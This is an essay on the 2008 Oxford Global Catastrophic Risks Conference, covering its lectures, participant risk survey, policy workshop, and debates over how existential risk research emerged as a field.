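# The 2008 Oxford Global Catastrophic Risks Conference and the formation of existential risk research

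## What took place in Oxford in July 2008

The Global Catastrophic Risks Conference was an academic meeting at the University of Oxford, from 17 to 20 July 2008, about disasters that could kill a large part or all of humanity. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group that the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024, organised the conference. On the first evening the institute also launched a book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom had edited with the Serbian astrophysicist Milan Ćirković. Existential risk research has since become a small academic field, and people who know its history disagree about how much the conference contributed to this. Anders Sandberg, who worked at the institute and spoke at the conference, wrote *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He calls the conference an important milestone in building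 an academic community around the subject, but warns readers that his history is not unbiased.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale, whether or not humanity recovers. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Every existential risk is therefore also a global catastrophic risk, but an influenza pandemic that killed fifty million people would be a global catastrophe and not an existential one. On the web page announcing the conference, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the organisers excluded an event with ten thousand deaths, included one with ten million, and saw no need yet for an exact cut-off in between.

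### The institute in 2008

A conference with two dozen speakers was a big undertaking for FHI, which was three years old and in its early years had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. James Martin, the founder of Oxford's James Martin 21st Century School, paid for the institute's start through the school and spoke up for it on his visits to the university. The school, later renamed the Oxford Martin School, continued to fund the institute directly until 2012, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*. Sandberg remembers that the researchers sometimes took on less relevant topics just to pay the bills, and that their first major project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement. In 2008, catastrophic risk was one of four research programmes, alongside enhancement, rationality and future technologies.

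The organisers wanted to draw academic interest to a neglected area and let specialists in different disasters compare methods. They had practical reasons for covering such different events together. An asteroid impact, a supervolcano and a nuclear war would all throw soot and dust into the atmosphere and cool the planet, so the same climate research applies to all three. A pandemic and a terrorist bomb would both do much of their harm afterwards, through social disruption. Anyone with limited money to spend on prevention also has to compare the risks. Bostrom made much the same case in his opening remarks, which the American journalist Ronald Bailey reported in Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*. Bostrom also said that the largest risks all came from human activity and were probably decades away, which left time to study them. He thought the conference might be the first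 to cover the whole range of global catastrophic risks.

### The lectures

The conference programme (Future of Humanity Institute, 2008) lists 21 lectures by 24 speakers, excluding Bostrom's introduction and Ćirković's closing words. Most lasted about fifty minutes. They ran one after another in a single lecture theatre at the Saïd Business School, so an astronomer who attended the whole conference also heard lectures on insurance and nanotechnology. The institute's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) groups the lectures under four themes: nine on "contexts", six on nature, two on hostile acts and four on unintended consequences.

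Sir Crispin Tickell, a retired British diplomat, gave the keynote on the Thursday evening, though it had little in common with the three days that followed. He spoke about the strain that population growth puts on land, water, climate and other species, and called for a radical change in thinking about global governance. Bailey, who disputed much of this in print, described him as an old-fashioned green catastrophist.

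The talks on contexts dealt with problems common to many disasters. Jonathan Wiener spoke on what he called the tragedy of the uncommons. Societies can learn to manage pollution or a shrinking resource because they see the damage build up, but a very rare catastrophe comes without the visible warning that would prompt a political response. Peter Taylor described how insurers use computer models to estimate extreme losses, and why he expected those models to fall short for new dangers such as biotechnology. Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at the European particle physics laboratory CERN, discussed the fear that a new high-energy experiment might set off something destructive. CERN was then about to start the Large Hadron Collider.

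Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, lectured on social collapse. The severity of wars and some other disasters seems to follow a power law, meaning that the frequency of events falls by a constant factor each time their size goes up tenfold. If events ten times as deadly are less than ten times as rare, the largest ones account for most of the expected deaths. In that case, anyone who worries about war should worry mainly about one that kills most people on Earth. Hanson argued that what happens after that depends on how much people differ in their ability to withstand the shock. If they differ little, a slightly worse event would kill everyone, so prevention is the only hope. If they differ a lot, it may help to make them differ more by building refuges from which a few survivors could start again.

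Three of the talks under this heading were about the people who think about catastrophe. James Hughes, a bioethicist, argued that secular hopes and fears about technology repeat the patterns of religious millennialism, including its fatalism and messiahs. Steve Rayner, who directed Oxford's James Martin Institute, compared modern predictions of disaster with medieval prophecy and Melanesian cargo cults, and asked what social conditions make such predictions believable. His institute co-sponsored the conference, as Bailey noted in Reason's *TEOTWAWKI!*, so at least one of the hosts had doubts about such predictions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave the first of his two lectures, on how to keep an engineer's frame of mind when thinking about the end of the world.

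The first four of Saturday's eight lectures were on astronomy. David Morrison reported that the Spaceguard Survey, a search for asteroids that come near the Earth, had already found more than 80% of the most dangerous ones, though no international body was responsible for deflecting them. William Napier agreed that a sudden extinction by impact looked unlikely based on thirty years of observations, but that conclusion assumes that astronomers have seen a representative sample of the objects that could hit the Earth. Large comets are rare and nobody understands well how they break up, and Napier thought that passing through the debris of one could bring down civilisation. Arnon Dar covered exploding stars, and Fred Adams described the universe's future over trillions of years until it goes dark, a subject of little practical use to policymakers.

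The theme of nature also covered disease. The virologist John Oxford spoke on the influenza of 1918 and pointed out that people had ignored the warning from small outbreaks in 1916. Ali Nouri's lecture on biotechnology came under the same heading, though it concerned weapons. Scientists had recently rebuilt the 1918 virus from scratch, and Nouri argued that the automation and centralisation of such work created opportunities to install safeguards.

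Both lectures on hostile acts were about nuclear weapons. Joseph Cirincione, president of the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that works for disarmament, said the world had about 26,000 warheads, with several thousand ready to launch within fifteen minutes. He recalled the morning in 1995 when Russian officers mistook a Norwegian weather rocket for an attack and advised President Yeltsin to fire. William Potter and Gary Ackerman then assessed nuclear terrorism. According to Bailey's closing dispatch for Reason, *The End of Humanity*, Potter cited an estimate that nineteen people with six million dollars and 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium could build a crude bomb. Ackerman cited an expert who gave even odds of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years, but none occurred. Bailey reported that these speakers conceded that neither nuclear war nor nuclear terrorism threatened human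 extinction.

Yudkowsky gave the only lecture on artificial intelligence, his second of the conference, on the Sunday morning. He began with a diagram of all possible minds, in which human minds occupied a small dot, to show that two AI systems could differ from each other far more than people differ from chimpanzees. A machine that ran a million times faster than a brain would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. If it had access to its own source code, it could also improve itself, and the improved version could do so again, a process he called an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky thought a "friendly" AI, one with goals compatible with human welfare, would help against every other risk, but that there was only one chance to get it right and no known method for doing so. He called for mathematical research on the problem, a recommendation that Bailey found "somewhat self-serving".

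Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix spoke next about molecular manufacturing, the idea of desktop factories that would build products atom by atom. They feared cheap, enormously powerful weapons and an arms race in which each side would have reason to strike first. Rafaela Hillerbrand, Sandberg and Toby Ord spoke on the chance that a risk calculation is itself mistaken. Dave Frame gave the last lecture, on whether climate change could become an existential risk. He noted that many well-informed people thought such speculation lay too far outside established science.

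### Disputes in the room

A few days later Sandberg (2008), in *Yaaay! We're doomed!*, wrote that practically every disagreement at the conference came down to probability. Part of the trouble was the time span. A giant meteor will almost certainly hit the Earth eventually, but almost certainly not in the next fifty years, so people with different periods in mind could argue without disagreeing about any fact. He summarized the leading existential worries as bioweapons, nanotechnology weapons, superintelligence and disasters nobody had yet thought of. Climate change came across as slow and comparatively mild.

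Sandberg also wrote that nobody took physics disasters seriously, which is a little too strong. In *Should We Ban Physics?*, Yudkowsky describes a participant who proposed a rule for risky experiments. As Yudkowsky read it, the rule would have stopped any experiment that created a new physical situation, including the Large Hadron Collider. The participant denied that the rule went so far, and the two were still arguing when Yudkowsky wrote the piece.

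Hanson suggested selling tickets to his refuges on a market. The price of a place would rise when buyers thought a particular disaster more likely, so everyone else could judge the danger from the price. Wood (2008), in *Rationally considering the end of the world*, reports that audience members objected that this was gambling on mass death and that it was unjust to shut others out. Wood liked the aim but expected the scheme to be impractical.

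### The survey

During the conference, FHI gave participants a questionnaire asking for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. For each type of disaster, participants estimated the chance of at least a million deaths, of at least a billion, and of human extinction. The figures below are medians from *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008).

| Risk before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
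|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Overall risk of extinction | – | – | 19% |

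The AI estimates follow a different pattern from the others. Respondents thought a natural pandemic that killed a million people was more likely than not, but gave it almost no chance of killing everyone. For AI, the median estimate was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, which fits Yudkowsky's view of AI as a danger with no outcome between safety and extinction.

Sandberg and Bostrom asked readers to take the numbers "with a grain of salt", and there are good reasons to. The survey was informal. They left out blank answers, but some people may have left a blank to mean zero, in which case the medians are too high. They plotted the individual answers but did not state how many people replied. The respondents had chosen to attend a four-day conference on catastrophic risks, and many were lecturing on those risks. Sandberg and Bostrom also mention the availability heuristic, the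 habit of judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind.

The overall figure of 19% invites a check. If the eight listed risks were independent, the chance of escaping all of them would be the product of the chances of escaping each one:

1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997) ≈ 0.16

The result is about 16%, but its closeness to 19% means little because the categories overlap and medians can't be combined this way. Nuclear wars are wars, and an army might well use nanotechnology weapons in a war. If three people each gave a different disaster a 30% chance and the other two no chance, the median for every disaster would be zero, while the median for the total would be 30%. The list also left out risks that respondents wrote in, including totalitarian world government, climate disasters, asteroids and physics experiments. The 19% reflects the impressions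 of a group of interested people in July 2008 rather than a calculation.

The same respondents disagreed over what to do about nanotechnology, AI and cognitive enhancement. Some wanted governments to avoid funding them, while others wanted crash programmes so that the right people would develop them first.

### Audience and press

Nobody seems to have published an attendance figure or a budget for the conference. Bailey saw a "small, and rather dapper audience" on the opening evening. Registration was open, and not everyone who came was an academic. Wood worked for the smartphone software company Symbian and took holiday to attend. Bailey disclosed that FHI paid his travel costs and said the institute had placed no conditions on his reporting. According to Hughes (2008), in *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford*, the purpose was to bring together some of the book's authors,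 and many of the party spent their evenings in the Eagle and Child pub, next door to where they were staying.

Press coverage was modest. CNN called the event the first of its kind in a preview, reproduced in the blog post *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* (2008). Most of the preview was about transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did not speak at the conference. A short notice in Times Higher Education's *University of Oxford* (2008) quoted Bostrom on the need for understanding and cost-effective precautions rather than gloom. Bailey's three dispatches for Reason were the fullest coverage by a journalist.

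### The policy workshop of 21 July

On the Monday after the conference, Tickell chaired a one-day workshop that his Policy Foresight Programme at Oxford held jointly with FHI. *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell 2008) describes the day. The workshop was meant to bring academics and policymakers together to discuss what governments, particularly the British government, could do immediately to make society more resilient. Of the 28 listed participants, 15 had lectured at the conference. Only two were serving British officials: Dan Hamza-Goodacre, who worked on adaptation to climate change at the environment department, and John Tesh of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit for emergencies.

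The workshop produced six recommendations. Three were for the government to fund more research on the most severe catastrophes that could happen in the next 10 to 50 years, to do more in international efforts to stop the spread of highly enriched uranium, and to promote an international process for assessing biotechnologies that could help make a weapon of mass destruction. Potter thought Britain had been "unacceptably silent" on the spread of enriched uranium. The other three recommendations dealt with several catastrophes striking at once, with forecasting methods, and with the Climate Change Bill then before Parliament. None covered AI or nanotechnology, the two subjects at the top of the survey.

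Tesh described the National Risk Register, a ranking of the emergencies likely to strike Britain over the following five years, which the government was due to publish that August. One participant objected that some of the greatest risks were more than fifteen years away, and that the country would be much less resilient if it waited until then to prepare. Tesh replied that his unit was free to look further ahead, but that a five-year assessment caught most of the common risks in good time.

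## Three accounts of how the field began

Histories of existential risk research start at different points. Sandberg gives the 2008 conference and book a leading role. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) starts with an article that Bostrom published in 2002 and credits much of the later growth to effective altruism, a movement that took shape from about 2009 and seeks to do the most good with given resources. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) goes back to the scientists of the 1940s who helped build the atomic bomb and then tried to limit the danger from it. SJ Beard co-wrote both chapters, which are compatible because the first dates a unified academic field and the second dates the study of the danger itself.

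Each of these writers has a stake in the history they describe. Sandberg joined FHI in January 2006 and stayed until it closed. Beard and Torres place themselves in a newer school of existential risk research that is critical of Bostrom's approach. Bronson was running the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* when her chapter came out, and the chapter treats the *Bulletin* as a pioneer.

### The conference as a milestone

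Sandberg describes field-building as convincing other researchers that a new topic deserves study, showing that progress is possible, drawing up research agendas, setting up organisations and, if all goes well, helping to direct money to them. He lists the 2008 volume, the conference and the workshops around it as a key achievement of the institute's early years, and says they brought a field together.

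A good practical argument supports this view. In 2002 existential risk was the subject of an article by one young philosopher, which could define the problem but couldn't provide colleagues to work on it. By the end of July 2008 an asteroid astronomer, an insurer and an expert on nuclear terrorism had presented their work to each other as parts of one problem, and anyone who wanted to learn about the whole range of risks could buy a single book from a university press.

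Sandberg's own claims are fairly modest, though. His chapter on the early years has three sentences about the conference. He says that research on existential risk began in Bostrom's early papers and that the 2008 volume solidified it, then moves on to a 2013 paper by Bostrom and Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). He doesn't include the conference in that sequence. He also writes that FHI was not the only early actor on many of its topics, and that some of its outside associates did most of the field-building. The institute offered them a stable place to visit and talk.

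Sandberg also describes the case of whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a human brain into software. FHI held a workshop on the subject in 2007 and published a technical roadmap based on it in 2008. FHI used the same method for existential risk research at almost the same time, yet Sandberg says that brain emulation has remained a small and somewhat specialised field. A meeting and a publication may be enough to start a field, but they do not explain why existential risk research grew so much more.

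### A paper and a movement

Beard and Torres have an explanation for both the start and the growth. They argue that Bostrom's article, "Existential Risks: Analyzing Human Extinction Scenarios and Related Hazards", changed the subject in two ways. Earlier writers had tended to take one danger at a time, while Bostrom treated them all as a class. Earlier writers had also worried about extinction and the collapse of civilisation, while Bostrom included any permanent loss of humanity's potential. He sorted the possible outcomes into four kinds:

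- Bangs: intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster.
- Crunches: humans survive but can never develop into something more advanced.
- Shrieks: some advanced "posthuman" form of life arises, but it achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses almost everything we value.

According to Beard and Torres, two beliefs lay behind this. One was a form of utilitarianism on which it is good to create more happy people as well as to make existing people happy. In a paper of 2003 Bostrom supposed that our supercluster of galaxies has 10¹³ stars and that an average star could support 10¹⁰ people, which gives

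10¹³ × 10¹⁰ = 10²³ people per century.

Compared with a number like that, even a world war hardly matters if humanity recovers from it. In the 2002 article, Bostrom called such disasters "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

The other belief was transhumanism, which implies that the lives at stake could be far better than ours as well as more numerous. But the technologies that might make this possible, such as genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI, are also among the most dangerous. The computer scientist Bill Joy argued in 2000 for giving up such research where it was too risky. Transhumanists couldn't accept that, so they needed to know how to develop these technologies safely. This persuasively explains why technology enthusiasts began to study how technology might cause human extinction.

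It also fits FHI's early work on human enhancement and the survey's high figures for nanotechnology weapons and AI. Some support also comes from outside the memoirs. *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2024) searched a database for documents containing the phrase "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and grouped them by shared references. One of the ten relevant groups was about transhumanism, which the paper attributes partly to the interests of early figures such as Bostrom.

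The growth came in what Beard and Torres call a second wave. Effective altruists first concentrated on global poverty. Some then reasoned that most of the people who will ever live may live in the future, so preventing extinction might do more good than anything else. The movement brought new researchers into the field and funded both new groups and existing ones, including FHI and the Singularity Institute. Beard and Torres think that by the time they were writing, a large portion of the field's scholars, maybe a significant majority, were effective altruists.

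The dates mostly support this account. Jehn and colleagues counted only around 10 documents in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023. Even allowing for slow academic publishing, there should have been more documents by 2010 if the conference and book had been enough to start the growth. Sandberg's figures for FHI's income also support this account. The Martin School's initial funding, with its extensions, came to £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, a foundation inspired by effective altruism, made a single grant of £13.3 million.

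The same figures show that the money came late, at least to FHI. Between 2005 and 2016, the institute got 60% of its funding from the Martin School, 20% from the insurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. Some of those donors may have been effective altruists, but the movement provided little of the institute's funding in its first decade.

The effective altruism movement also overlapped with the group in Oxford. Ord, who spoke at the 2008 conference, later co-founded Giving What We Can, one of the first effective altruist organisations. Beard and Torres attribute his decision to give away much of his income to the influence of the philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit, so there is no reason to think the conference prompted it. Still, Ord worked at FHI, so any history that credits effective altruism instead of FHI must account for his role in both.

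Beard and Torres never mention the 2008 conference. They mention other meetings, including a month-long one on global catastrophic risk at Gothenburg, so they probably did not think the 2008 conference was important enough to include. They still use its products, citing the 2008 volume for its classification of risks and its definition of a global catastrophic risk. They cite the 2008 survey as an example of the expert surveys that became prominent in the second wave, although FHI carried it out before effective altruism was an organised movement.

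### The scientists who were already worried

Beard and Bronson credit the "true foundation" of the subject to scientists and philosophers who worked during and shortly after the Second World War. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, started the *Bulletin* within months of the attack on Hiroshima. In 1957 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat began the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could talk. Beard and Bronson say that Pugwash did vital background work for the treaties on nuclear testing, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons between 1963 and 1972. These scientists therefore had a magazine, regular meetings and some influence on governments decades before anyone used the term "existential risk".

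They had even paired a conference with a book. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four other scientists published a model of "nuclear winter", in which soot from burning cities blocks out the sun and crops fail around the world. Sagan and the biologist Paul Ehrlich then organised a two-day conference on the long-term biological effects of nuclear war and co-wrote a book on the subject, *The Cold and the Dark* (1984). Their modelling was primitive, and other scientists objected that Sagan had gone to the press before the research was published. But Beard and Bronson credit the campaign with helping to inspire a Soviet pause in nuclear tests in 1985, and quote Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, on Sagan's influence. Nothing comparable followed the Oxford conference, whose policy workshop included two serving British officials.

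Beard and Torres would reply that Sagan and Ehrlich studied one danger, and that the new field began when Bostrom put the dangers together. Nuclear winter was indeed a single danger, but several writers had tried to cover the whole range before Bostrom. In 1979 the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov published *A Choice of Catastrophes*, which Beard and Bronson call the first non-fiction book to classify all the possible existential catastrophes. The philosopher John Leslie followed with *The End of the World* in 1996. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper from 2000, began with one hypothetical man-made extinction risk. It ended by recommending more generally that researchers study unlikely but catastrophic outcomes in areas such as climate change and the loss of species, because people usually underestimate how much would be lost through extinction.

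More work of this sort appeared between Bostrom's article and the conference. In *Our Final Century* (2003) the cosmologist Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. The American judge Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to several kinds of disaster in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), and in 2007 Jason Matheny argued in the journal *Risk Analysis* that reducing the risk of human extinction could be very cost-effective. The *Bulletin* had published warnings about biotechnology since the 1940s and AI since the 1970s. In 2007 it also formally made climate change a factor in setting its Doomsday Clock, which shows how close its editors think the world is to catastrophe.

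On this view, Oxford brought together work that was already under way, and the involvement of some of the people supports that. Rees wrote the foreword to the 2008 volume and Posner wrote a chapter. Arnon Dar, who lectured on exploding stars, had co-written a paper in 1999 on whether a particle collider could destroy the planet. In September 2008, two months after the conference, Sandberg, Matheny and Ćirković published an article in the *Bulletin* on how to reduce the risk of human extinction.

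The continuity has limits. By 2008 Asimov, Leslie, Rees and Posner had each written a book, but none of them had set up a research group to study the whole range of dangers, as Bostrom had. Rees co-founded one, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, in 2012. Beard and Torres note that many of the older scientists opposed civil defence and similar measures, partly because they feared that protection would make people more willing to run the risk. Scientists who thought this way would have been hard to persuade of Hanson's proposal to build refuges for a few survivors.

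### Histories from 2025

The most recent book-length account is *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, a popular history by the journalist Tom Ough. In the chapter on FHI, "The Misfit Prodigy," Ough (2025) says that global catastrophe was not yet an established academic discipline when the institute took it up, and he gives Bostrom's team much of the credit for making it one. His account is close to Sandberg's, except that he mentions the 2008 volume but not the conference. He agrees with Beard and Torres about money, writing that effective altruism later provided "considerable financial muscle" for FHI's ideas.

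Ough also considers what would have happened if FHI had never existed. He thinks other people would still have invented the study of AI governance, but the world would have been slower to notice the dangers of AI and would have fewer experts on them. This guess seems sensible, but it concerns an institute's nineteen years of work, and the effect of one conference must be much smaller.

Some of the credit that FHI gets belongs to Bostrom's earlier career. The subtitle of Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* calls the institute the research centre "that brought us the concept of existential risk", but FHI's closing page lists Bostrom's 2002 article among its key papers with the label "pre-FHI".

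In their 2025 review in *Earth System Dynamics*, Jehn and colleagues draw on all three accounts. They credit the 2002 article with introducing the term "existential risk" and the 2008 volume with bringing "global catastrophic risk" to prominence, and they place both in a much longer history of concern about human extinction. They also recommend that researchers create new conferences, so the Oxford meeting evidently did not meet that need permanently.

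### What would decide between them

The accounts disagree about whether the conference and the 2008 volume created a category that other researchers went on to use, and whether the people who met in Oxford built the institutes that came later.

Citations are the obvious evidence on the category, provided someone checks what they are for. A paper that takes its definition from the 2008 volume, or organises its research around it, counts for more than one that mentions it in a list. Dates also matter, and Jehn and colleagues say that the phrase "global catastrophic risk" was not in general use before 2008. However, a search for the phrase will miss everyone who studied the same dangers under another name, so it will overstate Oxford's importance and understate the *Bulletin*'s. The book and the conference also need separate treatment, because the book came out before most of the lectures and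 the discussions can't have shaped it.

The best evidence that the conference led to the institutes would be a founder's testimony that it introduced them to a partner or donor, or persuaded them to work on the subject. Memory is unreliable, and people like a story with a clear beginning, so the testimony also has to fit the dates. Many of the relationships were older than the conference. Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky had all belonged to the Extropians, an online group of transhumanists, and Hanson and Yudkowsky had been writing for the same blog since 2006. They would very likely have kept working together without the conference. It is more likely to have made a difference for people from outside that circle who first met its members there and stayed involved.

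## Did the conference and book create a research category?

If July 2008 produced a research category, most of the credit belongs to the Future of Humanity Institute's 2008 book. In its acknowledgements, Ćirković traces the project to a stay in Oxford in 2004, a year before the institute opened. The definitions were already in print by the first evening of the conference. The book had 25 authors and 22 chapters: an introduction, eight chapters on background and thirteen that each covered one risk.

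### Where the editors drew the line

Bostrom and Ćirković began by asking whether a book on volcanoes, tyrannies and runaway experiments was as ill-conceived as one on "Gardening, Matrix Algebra, and the History of Byzantium". They defined global catastrophic risk loosely and illustrated it with the same two death tolls as the conference web page, 10,000 as too few and 10 million as enough. They added that $10 billion of damage was too little, and that $10 trillion was enough even if some region escaped. Readers have tended to treat the upper figures as a threshold.

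The figures have no time limit, so they can include long-running causes of death. The editors estimated that infectious disease was killing about 15 million people a year and cardiovascular disease 18 million. They admitted that one could call these diseases ongoing global catastrophes, and wrote that it would be perverse if studying possible disasters drew attention away from actual ones.

They also sorted risks on a grid by scope (how many people a disaster affects) and intensity (how badly it affects them). "Terminal" intensity means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life.

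| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans-generational | – | – | Existential risks |
| Global | Warming by 0.001 °C | Spanish flu pandemic | Ageing? |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |

On a grid of scope and intensity, global catastrophic risks fill the four cells at the upper right, where the scope is global or greater and the intensity is endurable or worse. Probability would be a third axis.

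The 1918 influenza killed at least 20 to 50 million people, two to five times the upper figure, so it easily qualifies. The editors classed it as endurable even though it was terminal for those who died, so intensity must describe the effect on the affected population as a whole. Only 2–3% of those who fell ill died. Some later researchers set a much higher threshold. Beard and Torres quote a definition that requires the deaths of roughly 10% of humanity, or comparable damage. In 1918, when the world had about 1.8 billion people, that would have meant 180 million deaths, far more than the pandemic caused.

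A lasting world tyranny is harder to classify. It might kill fewer than 10 million people and keep the economy growing, and so fall below both the death and economic-loss thresholds. It would still meet the general definition because it would harm well-being. On the grid, a dictatorship that fell after fifty years would be global and endurable, while a permanent one would be existential, but nobody living under it could tell which it was.

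In his chapter on totalitarianism, Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian regimes have tended to end because a reformer succeeded the tyrant, or because people could see that life was better in other countries. Better surveillance and longer lives for dictators could make a reformist successor less likely, and a world government could leave people with no other countries to compare with their own. The editors accepted that nobody could put a precise probability on these outcomes, but they included the chapter because a book limited to risks with good statistics would have left out many of the largest risks.

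### Three headings and one book

The volume divides its risks into those from nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts. Bostrom and Ćirković said this grouping was only for convenience. An earthquake is natural, but the number of deaths depends on where people build and how well. Similarly, the wind determines where the fallout from a nuclear bomb lands, even though the bomb is a human product.

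The organisers put some risks under different headings at the conference than in the book. The book puts pandemics under unintended consequences, since travel and trade spread them, while the Future of Humanity Institute's lecture abstracts list the 1918 influenza under nature. The book puts both biotechnology and nanotechnology under hostile acts, but the conference put biotechnology under nature and nanotechnology under unintended consequences. This inconsistency suggests that the headings didn't matter much to anyone's research.

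The argument for a single field mattered, and it rested on more than the shared climate science and limited budgets that Bostrom mentioned in his opening remarks. People who study one danger at a time may fix on whichever is in fashion, or adopt a precaution against it that makes another danger worse. People studying different dangers also make the same mistakes, such as treating humanity's survival so far as strong evidence that extinction is unlikely. Ćirković explained in his chapter that this evidence is weak, because nobody would be around to observe the alternative.

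Michael Rampino's chapter on supervolcanoes gave the most practical example. The world then had about two months' supply of grain in storage, and a huge eruption could ruin harvests for several years. A larger stockpile would help after an eruption, an asteroid impact or a nuclear war, but someone responsible for only one of these risks might well decide that the grain cost too much.

### A method for very small probabilities

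A research category also needs methods that apply to the different risks it covers. The conference had a good one in the lecture by Hillerbrand, Ord and Sandberg on the chance that a risk calculation is mistaken. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) set out the argument in full that October, and a journal published the paper in 2010.

Suppose that a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs and A that the argument is sound. Then

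P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

The report supplies only P(X | A). To see what difference the rest can make, take some purely illustrative numbers: a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. This gives

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁷,

or about a hundred times the stated figure. Nearly all the risk now comes from the possibility of a mistake. For common events the correction hardly matters, which is why the method suits rare catastrophes in particular.

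A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not extravagant. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals do. The estimate comes from biomedicine, and physics may be more reliable. They also separate three ways in which an argument can fail:

- The theory can be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it.
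- The model can leave something out. An American nuclear test in 1954 released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers had neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium.
- The calculation can be wrong. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 after one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Their test case was the particle collider. In 1999 Dar and two colleagues had estimated a risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year that an American collider would create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert the whole planet into a different kind of matter. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would make the chance of some error about 0.3%. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the argument was flawed because it treated the Earth's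 survival as evidence without allowing for the fact that only survivors can observe it. Their corrected estimate was below 10⁻¹² per year, so fixing the flaw did not reveal a danger.

Mangano, who was on the other side of this question, was also on the conference programme. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper that cites a recording of his lecture, he spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. With the same illustrative doubts as before, the formula still gives about 10⁻⁷, and lowering the stated risk further would not change that estimate.

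Mangano's written analysis with Steven Giddings gave no probability, which made it stronger. They argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate. Any that did not evaporate would be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which also seemed unlikely. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised this structure because each argument applies if the one before it fails.

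They still thought that the safety report should not settle the question. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people. If society were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths, the chance that the report's argument was flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw, would have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they knew of no argument that it was.

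Ord and colleagues had no argument that it was higher, either, which is the method's main weakness. In the worked example, lowering the chance of disaster given a flaw from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹ brings the answer back to one in a billion. The formula can show that a tiny figure deserves little trust without supplying a better one. They did answer the worry that their reasoning would rule out every action, even dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a way for a pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster.

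The lecture can't have shaped the idea much. Its published abstract matches the paper's almost word for word, and all three authors worked at FHI. The basic point also appears in the volume, in Peter Taylor's chapter on insurance and the editors' comments on colliders.

### What the book left out

In his 2009 review of *Global Catastrophic Risks* in *Risk Analysis*, Seth Baum wrote that one could see the subject "emerging as its own field of study". Baum, who later founded a research institute on the subject, noted that earlier books on it had single authors, while this one brought together communities that normally worked apart. Seeing their work side by side exposed disagreements, such as whether the disputed physics experiments should go ahead. It also showed that several dangerous technologies raised the same regulatory problem, because each had substantial benefits.

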